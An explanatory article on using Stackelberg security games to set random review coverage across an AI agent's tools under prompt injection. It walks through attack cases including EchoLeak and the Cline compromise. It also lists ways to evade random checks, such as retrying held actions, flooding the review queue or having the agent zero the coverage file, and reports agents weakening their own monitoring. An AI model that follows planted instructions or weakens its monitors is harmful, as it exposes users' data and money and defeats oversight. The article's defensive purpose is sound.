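# Using Stackelberg security games to allocate monitoring across AI agent tools under prompt injection

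## Tool-using agents, injected instructions and limited oversight

A Stackelberg security game models a defender who has fewer guards than places to guard, and an attacker who studies how the defender uses them before choosing a target. Police forces and coast guards have used such models to plan patrols. People who give office work or programming to AI agents face a similar shortage, because the agents act faster than anyone can check. Much of what the agents read comes from strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the agents. Whoever runs an agent has to choose which of its actions to check, knowing that an attacker may find out and adjust.

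An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as sending email, running a command or making a payment. An *action* is one call of one tool, with its arguments, so an agent that sends forty emails has used one tool and taken forty actions. The model receives a task and a description of its tools, then writes a call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model reads the result and writes the next call. Anything a tool returns, including a web page or a stranger's email, therefore ends up in the same text as the user's request.

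An *office agent* at a small company might pay invoices, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), send email, edit files and change a calendar. To do this, it reads the company inbox, invoices attached to messages, shared documents and sometimes a supplier's website. Nearly everything it does is routine and harmless, but the damage it could do varies greatly by tool. Money sent to a thief's account may never come back, and nobody can recall a confidential file once it has been emailed out. A shell command can wipe a disk or copy out passwords. A bad edit to a document is a nuisance if someone keeps backups, and a bad calendar entry usually wastes half an hour of someone's time.

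### From planted text to harmful action

*Prompt injection* is text planted in content the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Specialists often call this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user typing a manipulative request straight into a chatbot. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term to Kai Greshake and colleagues. The loop just described creates the weakness because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of tokens (word fragments). Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Older injection attacks on databases had a dependable remedy, because a program can check that an input has the expected form, but free prose has no such form to check. Developers train models to ignore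 planted instructions, and filters catch some of them, but Google's security staff do not expect a final fix. Gavish (2026) calls this "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

The best-documented case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Researchers at the company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it ran:

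1. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment and no malware. It looks like ordinary business correspondence, so it passes the spam filter and also Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.
2. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about internal work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with it.
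3. The model now has confidential material and the attacker's instructions in the same text. It follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program displays the answer and automatically tries to load the image. That request carries the details to the attacker's server.

The employee clicked on nothing and saw, at most, a broken image. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and knew of no attack on a customer. *EchoLeak* therefore documents what an attacker could have done. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

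Copilot could not send email by itself, and it called no tool in the last step. The program that displayed its answer made the request, so a reviewer who approved every tool call would have had no outgoing message to approve.

In 2026, injected instructions reached agents' tools and harmed users. The security blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI bot that sorted the project's incoming reports read the title of one report as an instruction and executed it. This gave the attacker the token, in effect a password, for publishing Cline on the public registry from which developers install it. For the next eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the machine. The tampered package had about 4,000 downloads before it was taken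 down.

The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a Morse code message, sent through the social network X, to make the chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. This is a borderline case under the definition because the attacker addressed the bots directly instead of planting text in something they would read later. It still shows that a payment tool can be the last step in such an attack.

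In each of these cases the attacker is a person outside the system who acts through the agent. Computer security has long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent needs no goals of its own for this to happen. The attacker chooses the target and weighs the risk of discovery, so threatening the agent with punishment would be pointless. But the attacker can't rely on the agent, since a model may ignore planted text or carry out only half of it. An agent with harmful aims of its own would be a different opponent, because it would observe its surroundings from inside the system and need no planted text.

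### How common planted instructions are

Several groups went looking for injections in public text in 2026. They found a good many, most of them harmless or crude.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published count of injected instructions on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 archive of the public web, for 3,963 telltale phrases and then checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly 13 injections per million addresses. More than half, 8,469, try to make the model reading the page produce rubbish. Thousands more are defensive, placed by site owners to forbid the reuse of personal data or to reveal whether a visitor is a bot. Only 157 try to get a destructive command executed, and 13 ask for secrets or hidden instructions. Just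 54 templates account for 95% of all the injections. The injections rarely worked in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

In an April 2026 post on AI threats in the wild, Google reached a similar judgment from the same public archive. It found pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking and a few amateurish attempts at theft or vandalism, but no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not report the underlying count, so the increase gives little indication of how often an agent would encounter one.

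In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more alarming breakdown of attacker intents. Data destruction made up 14.2% and unauthorized transactions 6.2%, and one pair of websites carried an instruction to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. In the count by Khodayari and colleagues, command injection, the category nearest to data destruction, makes up about 1%. The categories do not match exactly, and the percentages depend heavily on the sample, which came from a security company's customers and sensors in one case and a web archive in the other. A defender should not use either set as the odds that the next attack will target the payment tool.

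The newest measurement comes from GitHub, where most open software projects keep their code and agents with real powers constantly read text from strangers. Anyone with an account can file a report (an *issue*) or propose a change. Nakibly and Babo examined about 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, looking for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI, or 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes that projects left for their own agents. Only 43 items, about one in 3.3 million, were attacks on someone else's agent.

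Those attacks fall unevenly. If they were spread evenly, an agent that read 10,000 items a day would meet one every eleven months, but more than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had studied the project's setup beforehand. In July 2026, for instance, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report on Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. In a hidden part of the report, they addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, named the shell tool it had, and told it to expose an access token.

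Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Earlier work they cite reports much higher success rates in laboratory attacks, up to 84% against AI coding editors through poisoned rule files.

All of these counts miss some injections. The web scans relied on known phrases, which are an unreliable signal. When Nakibly and Babo tried a phrase search on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, often people discussing prompt injection. Their own method looks only for concealed text, so it would miss attacks like the one on Cline, which was visible in an issue title. Neither kind of scan covers private email, where the office agent would encounter most text from strangers. The evidence supports a low background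 rate on public pages and a small number of careful attacks on agents with valuable permissions, but it gives no rate for a company inbox.

### What a defender can spend

The *defender* is whoever sets the agent's monitoring policy. This is a security team in a large firm and perhaps the owner in a small one. The defender has three resources, which act at different times.

Human review pauses an action until a person approves it. When the office agent proposes a payment, the software holds it while a person checks the payee, the amount and the invoice. Of the three, only human review lets a person judge the payment before the money leaves the account. It takes up the reviewer's attention and delays the agent's task until someone gets to the request. People who approve one harmless request after another also begin to approve without reading, so adding more reviews can make each one less careful.

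A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach. The agent can run any shell command, but only in an isolated part of the computer with no network connection and no company files, so a malicious command has little to destroy and nowhere to send what it finds. This works even if nobody recognises the attack. However, it also blocks legitimate actions that need the network, such as downloading an update somebody asked for. Microsoft faced a similar trade-off after EchoLeak. Its patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts, and Reddy and Gujral observe that Copilot may then overlook relevant information. Some tools cannot be isolated this way at all, such as a payment tool that has to send money outside the company.

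A log lets someone find and repair harm afterwards. The software records each action with its arguments, and a person or a program reviews the record later. Logging does not make the agent wait or remove any of its functions, but it helps only if someone reads the log, so it still requires attention later. Its usefulness also depends on whether the harm can be undone. With a log and a backup, an employee can restore an altered file in minutes. If a company loses a customer list and has only a log, it can identify the list but not recover it.

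The record must also cover the place where the action happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an attack researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it had access to a Gmail inbox. The stolen data left from the service's servers, so a company that searched its employees' browsers and computers could have found no trace of the theft.

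### Which actions to check

The defender must therefore decide which actions get which resource, which is hard because the attacker will move to whatever is left unwatched. Suppose the owner of the office agent ranks the tools by the damage they can do and assigns all the available review to payments. This is a sensible plan against the agent's own mistakes, which do not shift to other tools when payments are reviewed. But an attacker who learns of the rule will plant a request to email the customer list instead. If the owner then moves reviewers to email, fewer are left for payments. The sandbox can reduce the need to review the shell tool, but only for commands that do not need what the sandbox blocks.

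It is unclear how many attackers would adjust to a defender's monitoring policy. The people behind the thousands of copied injections on web pages do not; they paste the same text everywhere and mostly seem not to care what it hits. A defender who faced only these injections could count which tools they target and guard those. That would not be enough against the attackers who read a project's configuration before writing an injection, and who target agents that hold passwords and can run commands. Google expects more of these attackers, reasoning that attackers weigh cost against benefit, and that more capable agents make better targets while automation makes attacks cheaper.

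An attacker of that sort can use any fixed rule about what to check to work out what goes unchecked. The defender can instead choose what to check at random, so that no single action is certain to get through. The drawback is that a reviewer will sometimes read a calendar entry while a payment goes out unread.

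## Committing to a random inspection policy

The owner of the office agent could toss a coin before each payment and inspect the payment only if the coin lands heads. Whether that is a good policy depends on what an attacker does after learning of it. In game theory, the *leader* moves first, and the *follower* sees that move before choosing its own. Here the defender leads by fixing a policy, and the attacker follows by choosing a *target*, which for an agent means a tool or a category of actions. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced such games in 1934 to study competing firms.

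A *pure strategy* for the defender is one particular allocation of guards. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over possible allocations, and it gives each target a *coverage*, the probability that the defender checks an action there. The attacker's *best response* is the attack that benefits the attacker most, given the defender's policy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender chooses the policy that is best for the defender, knowing that the attacker will best-respond to whatever policy is chosen. The *strong* version, which nearly all the security literature uses, also assumes that if several attacks benefit the attacker equally, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. This is a strange assumption to make about an enemy, and the example below shows how much can depend on it.

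### Two targets and one guard

*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues) describes a system that schedules US Coast Guard patrols and gives a small example. Each target in the example has four payoffs, in arbitrary units. The outcome depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether the guard is there.

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
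|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

If the defender has one guard and always posts it at the same target, the attacker hits the other target. The defender gets −7 if the guard is at target 1 and −3 if it is at target 2.

Suppose the guard stands at target 1 with probability c and at target 2 the rest of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is −4c + 4(1 − c), or 4 − 8c, for attacking target 1 and −(1 − c) + 2c, or 3c − 1, for attacking target 2. Both equal 4/11 when c is 5/11, about 45%. The attacker prefers target 1 when c is below 5/11 and target 2 when c is above it.

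The defender gets 8c − 3 from an attack on target 1 and 10 − 17c from an attack on target 2. To find the best policy, the defender calculates the most it can get if the attacker chooses each target. The attacker will choose target 1 only if c is at most 5/11, which gives the defender at most 7/11, or 0.64. The attacker will choose target 2 only if c is at least 5/11, which gives the defender at most 25/11, or 2.27. So the defender commits to 5/11 and the attacker hits target 2. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 16*, sets out the same procedure for any finite game, with one small optimisation problem for each action the follower might take. He credits the efficient algorithms to Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006).

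The same guard now yields 2.27 instead of −3, but only because the attacker doesn't know where the guard is today. If the attacker could see the result of each draw, the defender would get −7 the five times in eleven that the guard was at target 1, and −3 the other six times. The average is −4.82, which is worse than leaving the guard permanently at target 2. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that once the attacker sees the draw, a random policy yields only an average of what the fixed policies would yield, so it cannot beat the best of them.

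### What the commitment is worth

If the two sides move at the same time, the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In this game the defender's coverage is again 5/11, but the attacker now hits target 1 with probability 17/25 and target 2 with probability 8/25, which lowers the defender's expected payoff to 1.16.

The attacker has to randomize between targets because the defender is free to react. If the attack always came at target 2, the defender would guard it full time, and an attacker who foresaw this would switch to target 1. Attacks are stable only when they give the defender no reason to prefer guarding one target over the other. Committing to a policy means giving up the freedom to react, and the defender gains 1.11 by doing so.

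Keeping such a promise is uncomfortable because every attack comes at target 2, and the guard is somewhere else five times in eleven. Any supervisor looking at the record would want to move the guard to target 2 permanently. Once the attacker noticed, the defender's payoff would return to −3.

Kroer's lecture has a starker example, in which an inspector decides whether to check another party who may cheat. The inspector loses 10 if cheating goes undetected, 6 if it is detected, and 1 if an inspection finds nothing. The other party gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 9 if caught. In the simultaneous game, the inspector checks one time in ten, the other party cheats one time in five, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2. If the inspector commits to the same one-in-ten rate beforehand, honesty becomes a best response and the inspector's expected payoff rises to −0.1.

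Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010) that committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than in the simultaneous game. Under the favourable tie rule, this is because the leader can commit to the strategy from its best Nash equilibrium, and the follower will then either respond as before or choose something the leader likes even better. The result needs mixed strategies, since a player who has to announce a fixed move in rock-paper-scissors loses.

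### When the attacker is indifferent

At coverage of exactly 5/11, the attacker earns 4/11 from either target. The defender gets 2.27 only if the attacker chooses target 2. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 0.64, which is less than in the simultaneous game.

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) explains that such ties are normal because an efficient policy avoids giving a target more protection than it needs, which usually leaves several targets equally attractive. The standard defence of the favourable rule is that the defender can break the tie with a tiny change in coverage. If the defender raises coverage of target 1 to 46%, the attacker gets 0.32 there and 0.38 at target 2, so the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets 2.18. A smaller change would bring the defender closer to 2.27. Because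 a smaller change is always possible, an equilibrium may not exist under the opposite rule, where ties go against the defender. This is largely why the literature settled on the favourable rule.

The small change works only if the defender knows the attacker's payoffs almost exactly. Suppose the attacker values an unguarded target 1 at 4.2 instead of 4. At 46% coverage, target 1 is then the better attack, and the defender gets 0.68 instead of 2.18. Coverage of 50% would keep the attacker on target 2 unless the true value exceeded 5, but the defender would get only 1.5. No one can estimate what a stranger gains from a stolen customer list to within 5%, so a defender of AI agents should expect to give up some payoff for a similar margin. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and derives audit policies under a pessimistic rule from the start.

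Sometimes no small change to the policy helps. Guo and colleagues construct a game with four targets and one guard, who must follow one of four routes. Under the standard solution, the defender should get −1/3. But the defender cannot lower coverage on the desired target without changing coverage on the others, and small changes yield at best about −2/3. A quite different policy gets close to −1/2. A reviewer who selects actions individually does not have this problem. It could arise with a sandbox that encloses both the shell and the file editor, because the defender could not change the protection of one without changing the other.

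### When the order of moves does not matter

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one side gains the other loses. The example becomes zero-sum if the defender's payoffs stay the same and the attacker's become their negatives. The attacker then chooses whichever attack is worse for the defender, so the defender should make the two equally bad. This happens when 8c − 3 = 10 − 17c, which gives c = 13/25, or 52%, and leaves the defender with 1.16 under either attack. This is the *maximin strategy*, the policy whose worst-case result is best for the defender.

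Committing gives the defender no advantage here. An attacker who moves second cannot push the defender's payoff below 1.16, and an attacker who moves at the same time can keep it from exceeding 1.16 by hitting target 1 with probability 17/25. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that these two limits are equal in every finite zero-sum game, so Stackelberg, Nash and maximin policies give the defender the same payoff. Ties are also harmless, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker leave the defender with the same payoff.

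The 52% policy is also useful in the original game. It secures 1.16 wherever the attack falls, so the defender doesn't need to estimate what the attacker wants. The 5/11 policy brings 2.27 if the attacker behaves as predicted and 0.64 if not. This qualifies a claim in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes security games for several kinds of AI oversight. The paper calls the assumption that the attacker observes the policy conservative, on the grounds that a policy that holds up when the attacker knows part of it will probably hold up in milder conditions. That is right in a zero-sum game, but in other games a Stackelberg policy may rely on the attacker seeing it and avoiding a sensitive target, so an attacker who never looked could do more damage.

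Attacks on agents are rarely zero-sum. An injected command that wipes a disk may destroy a week of the company's work and earn the attacker nothing. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves a weaker result for games like this. Under one condition, any policy that is best for a committed defender is also a Nash equilibrium policy in the simultaneous game. When that condition holds, a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the policy can use the Stackelberg coverage in both cases. In the two-target game, that coverage is 5/11 whether or not the attacker can see the policy, although the payoff still depends on which game the attacker is playing.

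The condition is that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The proof uses the fact that the defender's equilibrium policies in the simultaneous game are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a committed defender left the attacker with more than that minimum. The defender could then raise coverage on all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The attacker would still choose one of those targets, which would now be better guarded, so the original policy was not the best one. The condition is needed because the defender must be able to remove coverage from one target without changing the rest to make this adjustment.

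Without that freedom, the Stackelberg and Nash policies can differ sharply. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The defender does well if the attacker chooses target 1 and badly if the attacker chooses target 2, and the attacker has no reason to choose 3 or 4. A committed defender still sends the guard to 3 and 4 half the time, because constantly guarding the first pair would make target 1 unattractive and drive the attacker to target 2. This policy gives the defender a payoff of 9.5, compared with −2 in the simultaneous game. Such cases seem to be rare. When Korzhyk and colleagues tested games that broke the condition, the Stackelberg policy was almost always still a Nash policy.

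The equivalence fails much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once, even if guards can cover any single target. In another of the paper's examples, there are one guard, two simultaneous attacks and a sensitive target that costs the defender 11 if it is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. Guarding it hardly reduces the damage, so in the simultaneous game the defender leaves it open, and the expected loss is 12.5. A committed defender guards it two thirds of the time to divert both attacks, and loses 5. An attacker can easily inject an instruction for an agent to both make a payment and send an email, so a defender of agents should not rely heavily on the equivalence.

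The proof also shows a weakness that matters for agents. When the condition holds, the attacker's payoffs alone determine the coverage and how low the defender can force the attacker's best result. A company, however, knows its own loss from a stolen file far better than it knows the file's value to a thief. Suppose the defender gains nothing by catching an attack, as when a reviewer blocks an injected payment and leaves the company where it started. The defender's payoffs in the two-target game become 0 and −3 for target 1, and 0 and −7 for target 2. The best coverage is still 5/11. The defender now prefers an attack on target 1 and loses 1.64 by committing, against 2.10 in the simultaneous game.

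### Enforcing the odds in software

A police commander can announce that officers will check 45% of cars, but officers fall ill, follow hunches and go where they expect trouble. With an AI agent, a program between the model and its tools can draw a random number for each requested action and hold the action for review if the number falls below the stated coverage. Over many actions, the share held will match the policy, and reviews won't shift toward wherever the last attack came from. Software can therefore make the kind of commitment the theory assumes, at least for coverage, though this doesn't ensure that the reviewer will spot an attack.

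The program must hide the draw from both the attacker and the agent, because an attacker can plant instructions that depend on what the agent knows. If the program placed a note in the agent's context saying that the next payment would go unchecked, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait for such a note before paying. The defender would then be like the guard whose post the attacker can see. The program should make the draw only after the agent has submitted a complete action with its arguments, and it should use a random number generator whose output nobody can predict from earlier results.

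Holding an action for review always reveals the inspection to the agent, because the agent gets no immediate result. An attacker could inject an instruction to cancel any payment that doesn't go through at once and try again. With coverage of one half and a new random draw for each attempt, a payment tried up to four times would have a 94% chance of going through without review. The program can prevent this by refusing to let the agent withdraw a held action and by applying the first draw to any repeat of the same request. A request with a slightly altered amount or a second payee might still count as new, so the rule for what counts as a repeat needs some care. Reviewing logs afterwards avoids the problem, since the agent need never learn which entries someone will read.

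The agent must also be unable to change the policy. If the office agent's shell or file editor can reach the file that holds the coverage figures, an attacker could instruct the agent to set them to zero. The program that makes the draw, its settings and its log should be on a separate system, under an account whose password the agent does not have. This precaution also guards against agents that weaken monitoring without an attacker's involvement. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

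People can also undo the commitment. Deciding independently whether to inspect each action fixes the odds of inspection but lets the reviewer's workload vary. At 10% coverage, an agent that takes 200 actions a day will send its reviewer 20 on average, and usually between 12 and 28. On a heavy day, the owner may be tempted to approve the whole queue unread or have the program skip checks when the queue is full. An attacker who knew the program skipped checks could fill the queue by sending the company harmless requests, then plant the real instruction. To keep the stated odds, a defender has to make actions wait when the reviewer falls behind, or set the coverage low enough that the reviewer can keep up on a heavy day.

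## Dividing a review budget among tools

The program that draws random numbers for the office agent's actions needs a coverage figure for each tool. The standard security game supplies these figures if the owner can estimate how much damage an attacker could do through each tool and how many checks the reviewer has time for.

### The standard model

*The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) gives a general definition that fits most models in the field, including those behind the deployed systems. The defender has more targets than guards, the attacker picks one target, and every target has four payoffs, as in the Coast Guard example. The only restrictions on these payoffs are that the defender must prefer the attacked target to be guarded and the attacker must prefer it to be unguarded.

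*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the payoffs with a single target. If the attacker strikes when a guard is there, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10. If no guard is there, the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30. When the target is guarded with probability c, the attacker expects 30 − 40c from an attack, which is zero at c = 0.75. The defender expects 25c − 20, or −1.25 at that point. Above that level of coverage, an attacker with no other target would not attack. Xu includes this choice by adding a dummy target representing no attack.

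A guard can be in only one place at a time, so the coverage figures add up to at most the number of guards. Two guards can give four targets 50% coverage each, but not three targets 80% each. In the simplest version of the model, any guard can go to any target. Xu notes that the police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport fit this version. A reviewer who can open any action in a queue also fits it. Air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out on one plane has to return on another.

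The model also keeps the Coast Guard example's assumption that payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded. This greatly reduces the calculation, because two policies with the same coverage give both sides the same expected payoffs. Ten guards can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the defender needs to choose only 100 coverage figures, one for each target. The assumption fits an agent less well, because an agent may do harm by reading a file with one tool and emailing it with another.

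### Two checks for five tools

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes agent oversight as a resource-allocation problem because human attention is finite. Suppose the office agent uses each of its five tools exactly once per task, and the reviewer has time to check two of the five actions. An attacker who gets an instruction into the task can corrupt one action. If nobody checks that action, the company loses 10 for a payment, 8 for a shell command, 6 for an email, 4 for a file edit and 2 for a calendar entry. These figures are invented, and a real owner's estimates would be rough.

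In this simplified example, the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the company loses. A check always catches an attack, although real reviewers miss some, and neither side gains or loses anything from a caught attack. The company therefore loses v(1 − c) on average from an attack on a tool with loss v and coverage c, and the attacker will choose the tool with the highest average loss.

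The owner therefore wants to make the highest of the five figures, k, as low as possible. This means finding the smallest k for which v(1 − c) is at most k for every tool, the five coverage figures add up to at most 2, and each coverage figure is between 0 and 1. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, write the general zero-sum game in the same form.

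A zero-sum game assumes that the attacker wants to hurt the company as much as possible. In some games this is close to the truth. Xu's example is fare evasion on a metro, where the passenger's fine is the operator's gain and the unpaid fare is the operator's loss. For prompt injection the assumption is a precaution, since the resulting maximin policy does not depend on what the attacker wants. An owner who was certain that attackers wanted only money and customer lists could check every payment and email and leave the shell unwatched. The company would lose nothing if the owner was right, but an attacker with other aims could use the shell and cause a loss of 8.

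### Raising coverage until the attacker is indifferent

For five tools, the owner can solve the problem by hand with a method that Kiekintveld and colleagues call ORIGAMI. It starts with no coverage anywhere and repeatedly makes the attacker's most attractive targets less attractive:

1. List the tools in order of what an unchecked attack pays. The payment tool comes first, at 10.
2. Raise coverage of payments until an attack there pays no more than an attack on the shell, the next tool on the list. This takes coverage of 20%, because 10 × 0.8 = 8.
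3. Raise coverage of payments and the shell together, keeping the two attacks equally profitable, until both pay 6. Email is now as attractive as either of them and joins the group.
4. Continue down the list in the same way until there is not enough coverage left to bring in the next tool.
5. Divide whatever remains among the tools already in the group, so that attacks on them stay equally profitable.

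The table shows the coverage each tool needs as the attacker's best payoff falls.

| Attacker's best payoff | Payment | Shell | Email | File edit | Calendar | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 3.12 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 2.00 |
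| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.72 |

Two checks are enough to lower the payoff to 4 but not to 2, so the final payoff, k, lies between them. The first four tools all end with v(1 − c) = k, so each has coverage of 1 − k/v. Their coverages must add up to the two available checks, so 4 − k(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 2, which gives k ≈ 3.12. The calendar gets no coverage because even an unchecked attack there has a payoff of only 2.

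No other division of the two checks does better. The four covered tools already share all the available coverage, so any other division gives at least one of them less, and an attack on that tool would yield more than 3.12. Even an occasional check of a calendar entry takes coverage from a tool that the attacker would rather use.

Once the attacker's best payoff has fallen to 4, the owner has 0.57 of a check left, and most of it goes to the less valuable tools. File edits receive 0.22 and payments only 0.09. Making an attack one unit less profitable takes 25 percentage points of added coverage for file edits but only 10 for payments, because the attacker loses more when an attack on payments is caught.

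Kiekintveld and colleagues add a second stopping rule for attacks that benefit the attacker even when the defender catches them. Suppose the owner checks payments only after the money has left, and the bank then recovers half of it. The attacker still gains 5 from a caught payment, and more checking can't reduce that. The method therefore stops once it has payments checked 100% of the time, the shell 37.5% and email 17%. These add up to 1.54 checks, and the remaining 0.46 doesn't help in the model because the attacker would keep choosing payments. The owner would do better to check payments before they go out.

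When a caught attack brings the defender a gain, the losses alone no longer determine the order. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two guards protect four targets. At each of the first two targets, the defender loses 2 from an unguarded attack and gains 1 from a guarded one. At each of the other two, the loss is 1 and the gain is 2. A guard therefore improves the defender's result by 3 at every target. But for all four attacks to give the defender an expected payoff of zero, each of the first two targets needs coverage of two thirds and each of the other two needs only one third, because an unguarded attack on the first two does more damage.

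The calculation would be fast even for an agent with several hundred tools, though estimating the loss for each tool would take much longer. In a single trial on 2009 hardware, ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in about an hour and a half. The best earlier program for this kind of game ran out of memory at around 20 targets when the defender had five guards.

### From coverage figures to actual checks

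The reviewer must still turn coverage of 0.69 for payments and 0.61 for the shell into a choice of which two actions to open. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that whenever any guard can go to any target, some lottery over complete allocations produces the required coverage exactly. Xu and colleagues mention comb sampling, a simple way to run such a lottery.

For the office agent, it works as follows. Lay the four coverage figures end to end along a line of length 2, so that payments occupy the stretch from 0 to 0.69, the shell the stretch from there to 1.30, email the stretch up to 1.78 and file edits the rest. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, mark that point on the line, and mark a second point exactly 1 further along. The reviewer checks the two tools on whose stretches the marks fall. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two marks never land on the same tool, and a tool's chance of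 selection equals the length of its stretch. The result is the following schedule:

| Pair of tools checked | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Payment and email | 39% |
| Payment and shell | 30% |
| Shell and file edit | 22% |
| Shell and email | 9% |

If the program drew separately for each action, as in the scheme described earlier, the reviewer would receive nothing in about one task in twenty and four actions in nearly as many. Under the paired schedule, the reviewer always receives two. But that schedule never checks a payment and a file edit in the same task, so an attacker who saw the program hold a payment would know that the file edit would not be checked.

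### Four policies compared

An owner who doesn't use game theory might check all five tools equally often, always check the two most dangerous ones, or check each tool in proportion to the loss it could cause. With two checks, equal checking gives every tool 40% coverage. Proportional checking gives a tool with loss v coverage of 2v/30, since the five losses add up to 30. That is 67% for payments, 53% for the shell, 40% for email, 27% for file edits and 13% for the calendar. The table shows the average loss from an attack on each tool under these three policies and the optimal one.

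| Policy | Payment | Shell | Email | File edit | Calendar | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal checks | 6.00 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Always payment and shell | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| In proportion to loss | 3.33 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 2.93 | 1.73 | 3.73 |
| Optimal | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.00 | 3.12 |

Checking every tool equally does badly because it reviews the calendar as much as payments. Always checking the two most dangerous tools does just as badly because the attacker moves to email, which security researchers call *substitution*. The owner would see a perfect record on payments and might conclude that the policy was working.

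Such fixed priorities are still standard advice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's load, and slowing or pausing agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds the limit. This second recommendation prevents the worst of the substitution. The office agent's emails are external and irreversible, so they would need review along with payments and shell commands, and the owner would have to find time for three checks per task instead of two. The attacker would then turn to file edits, at a loss of 4. The optimal random policy has a lower worst-case loss than that with only two checks, and with three it reduces the loss to 1.75.

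| Checks per task | Always the most dangerous tools | Optimal random policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

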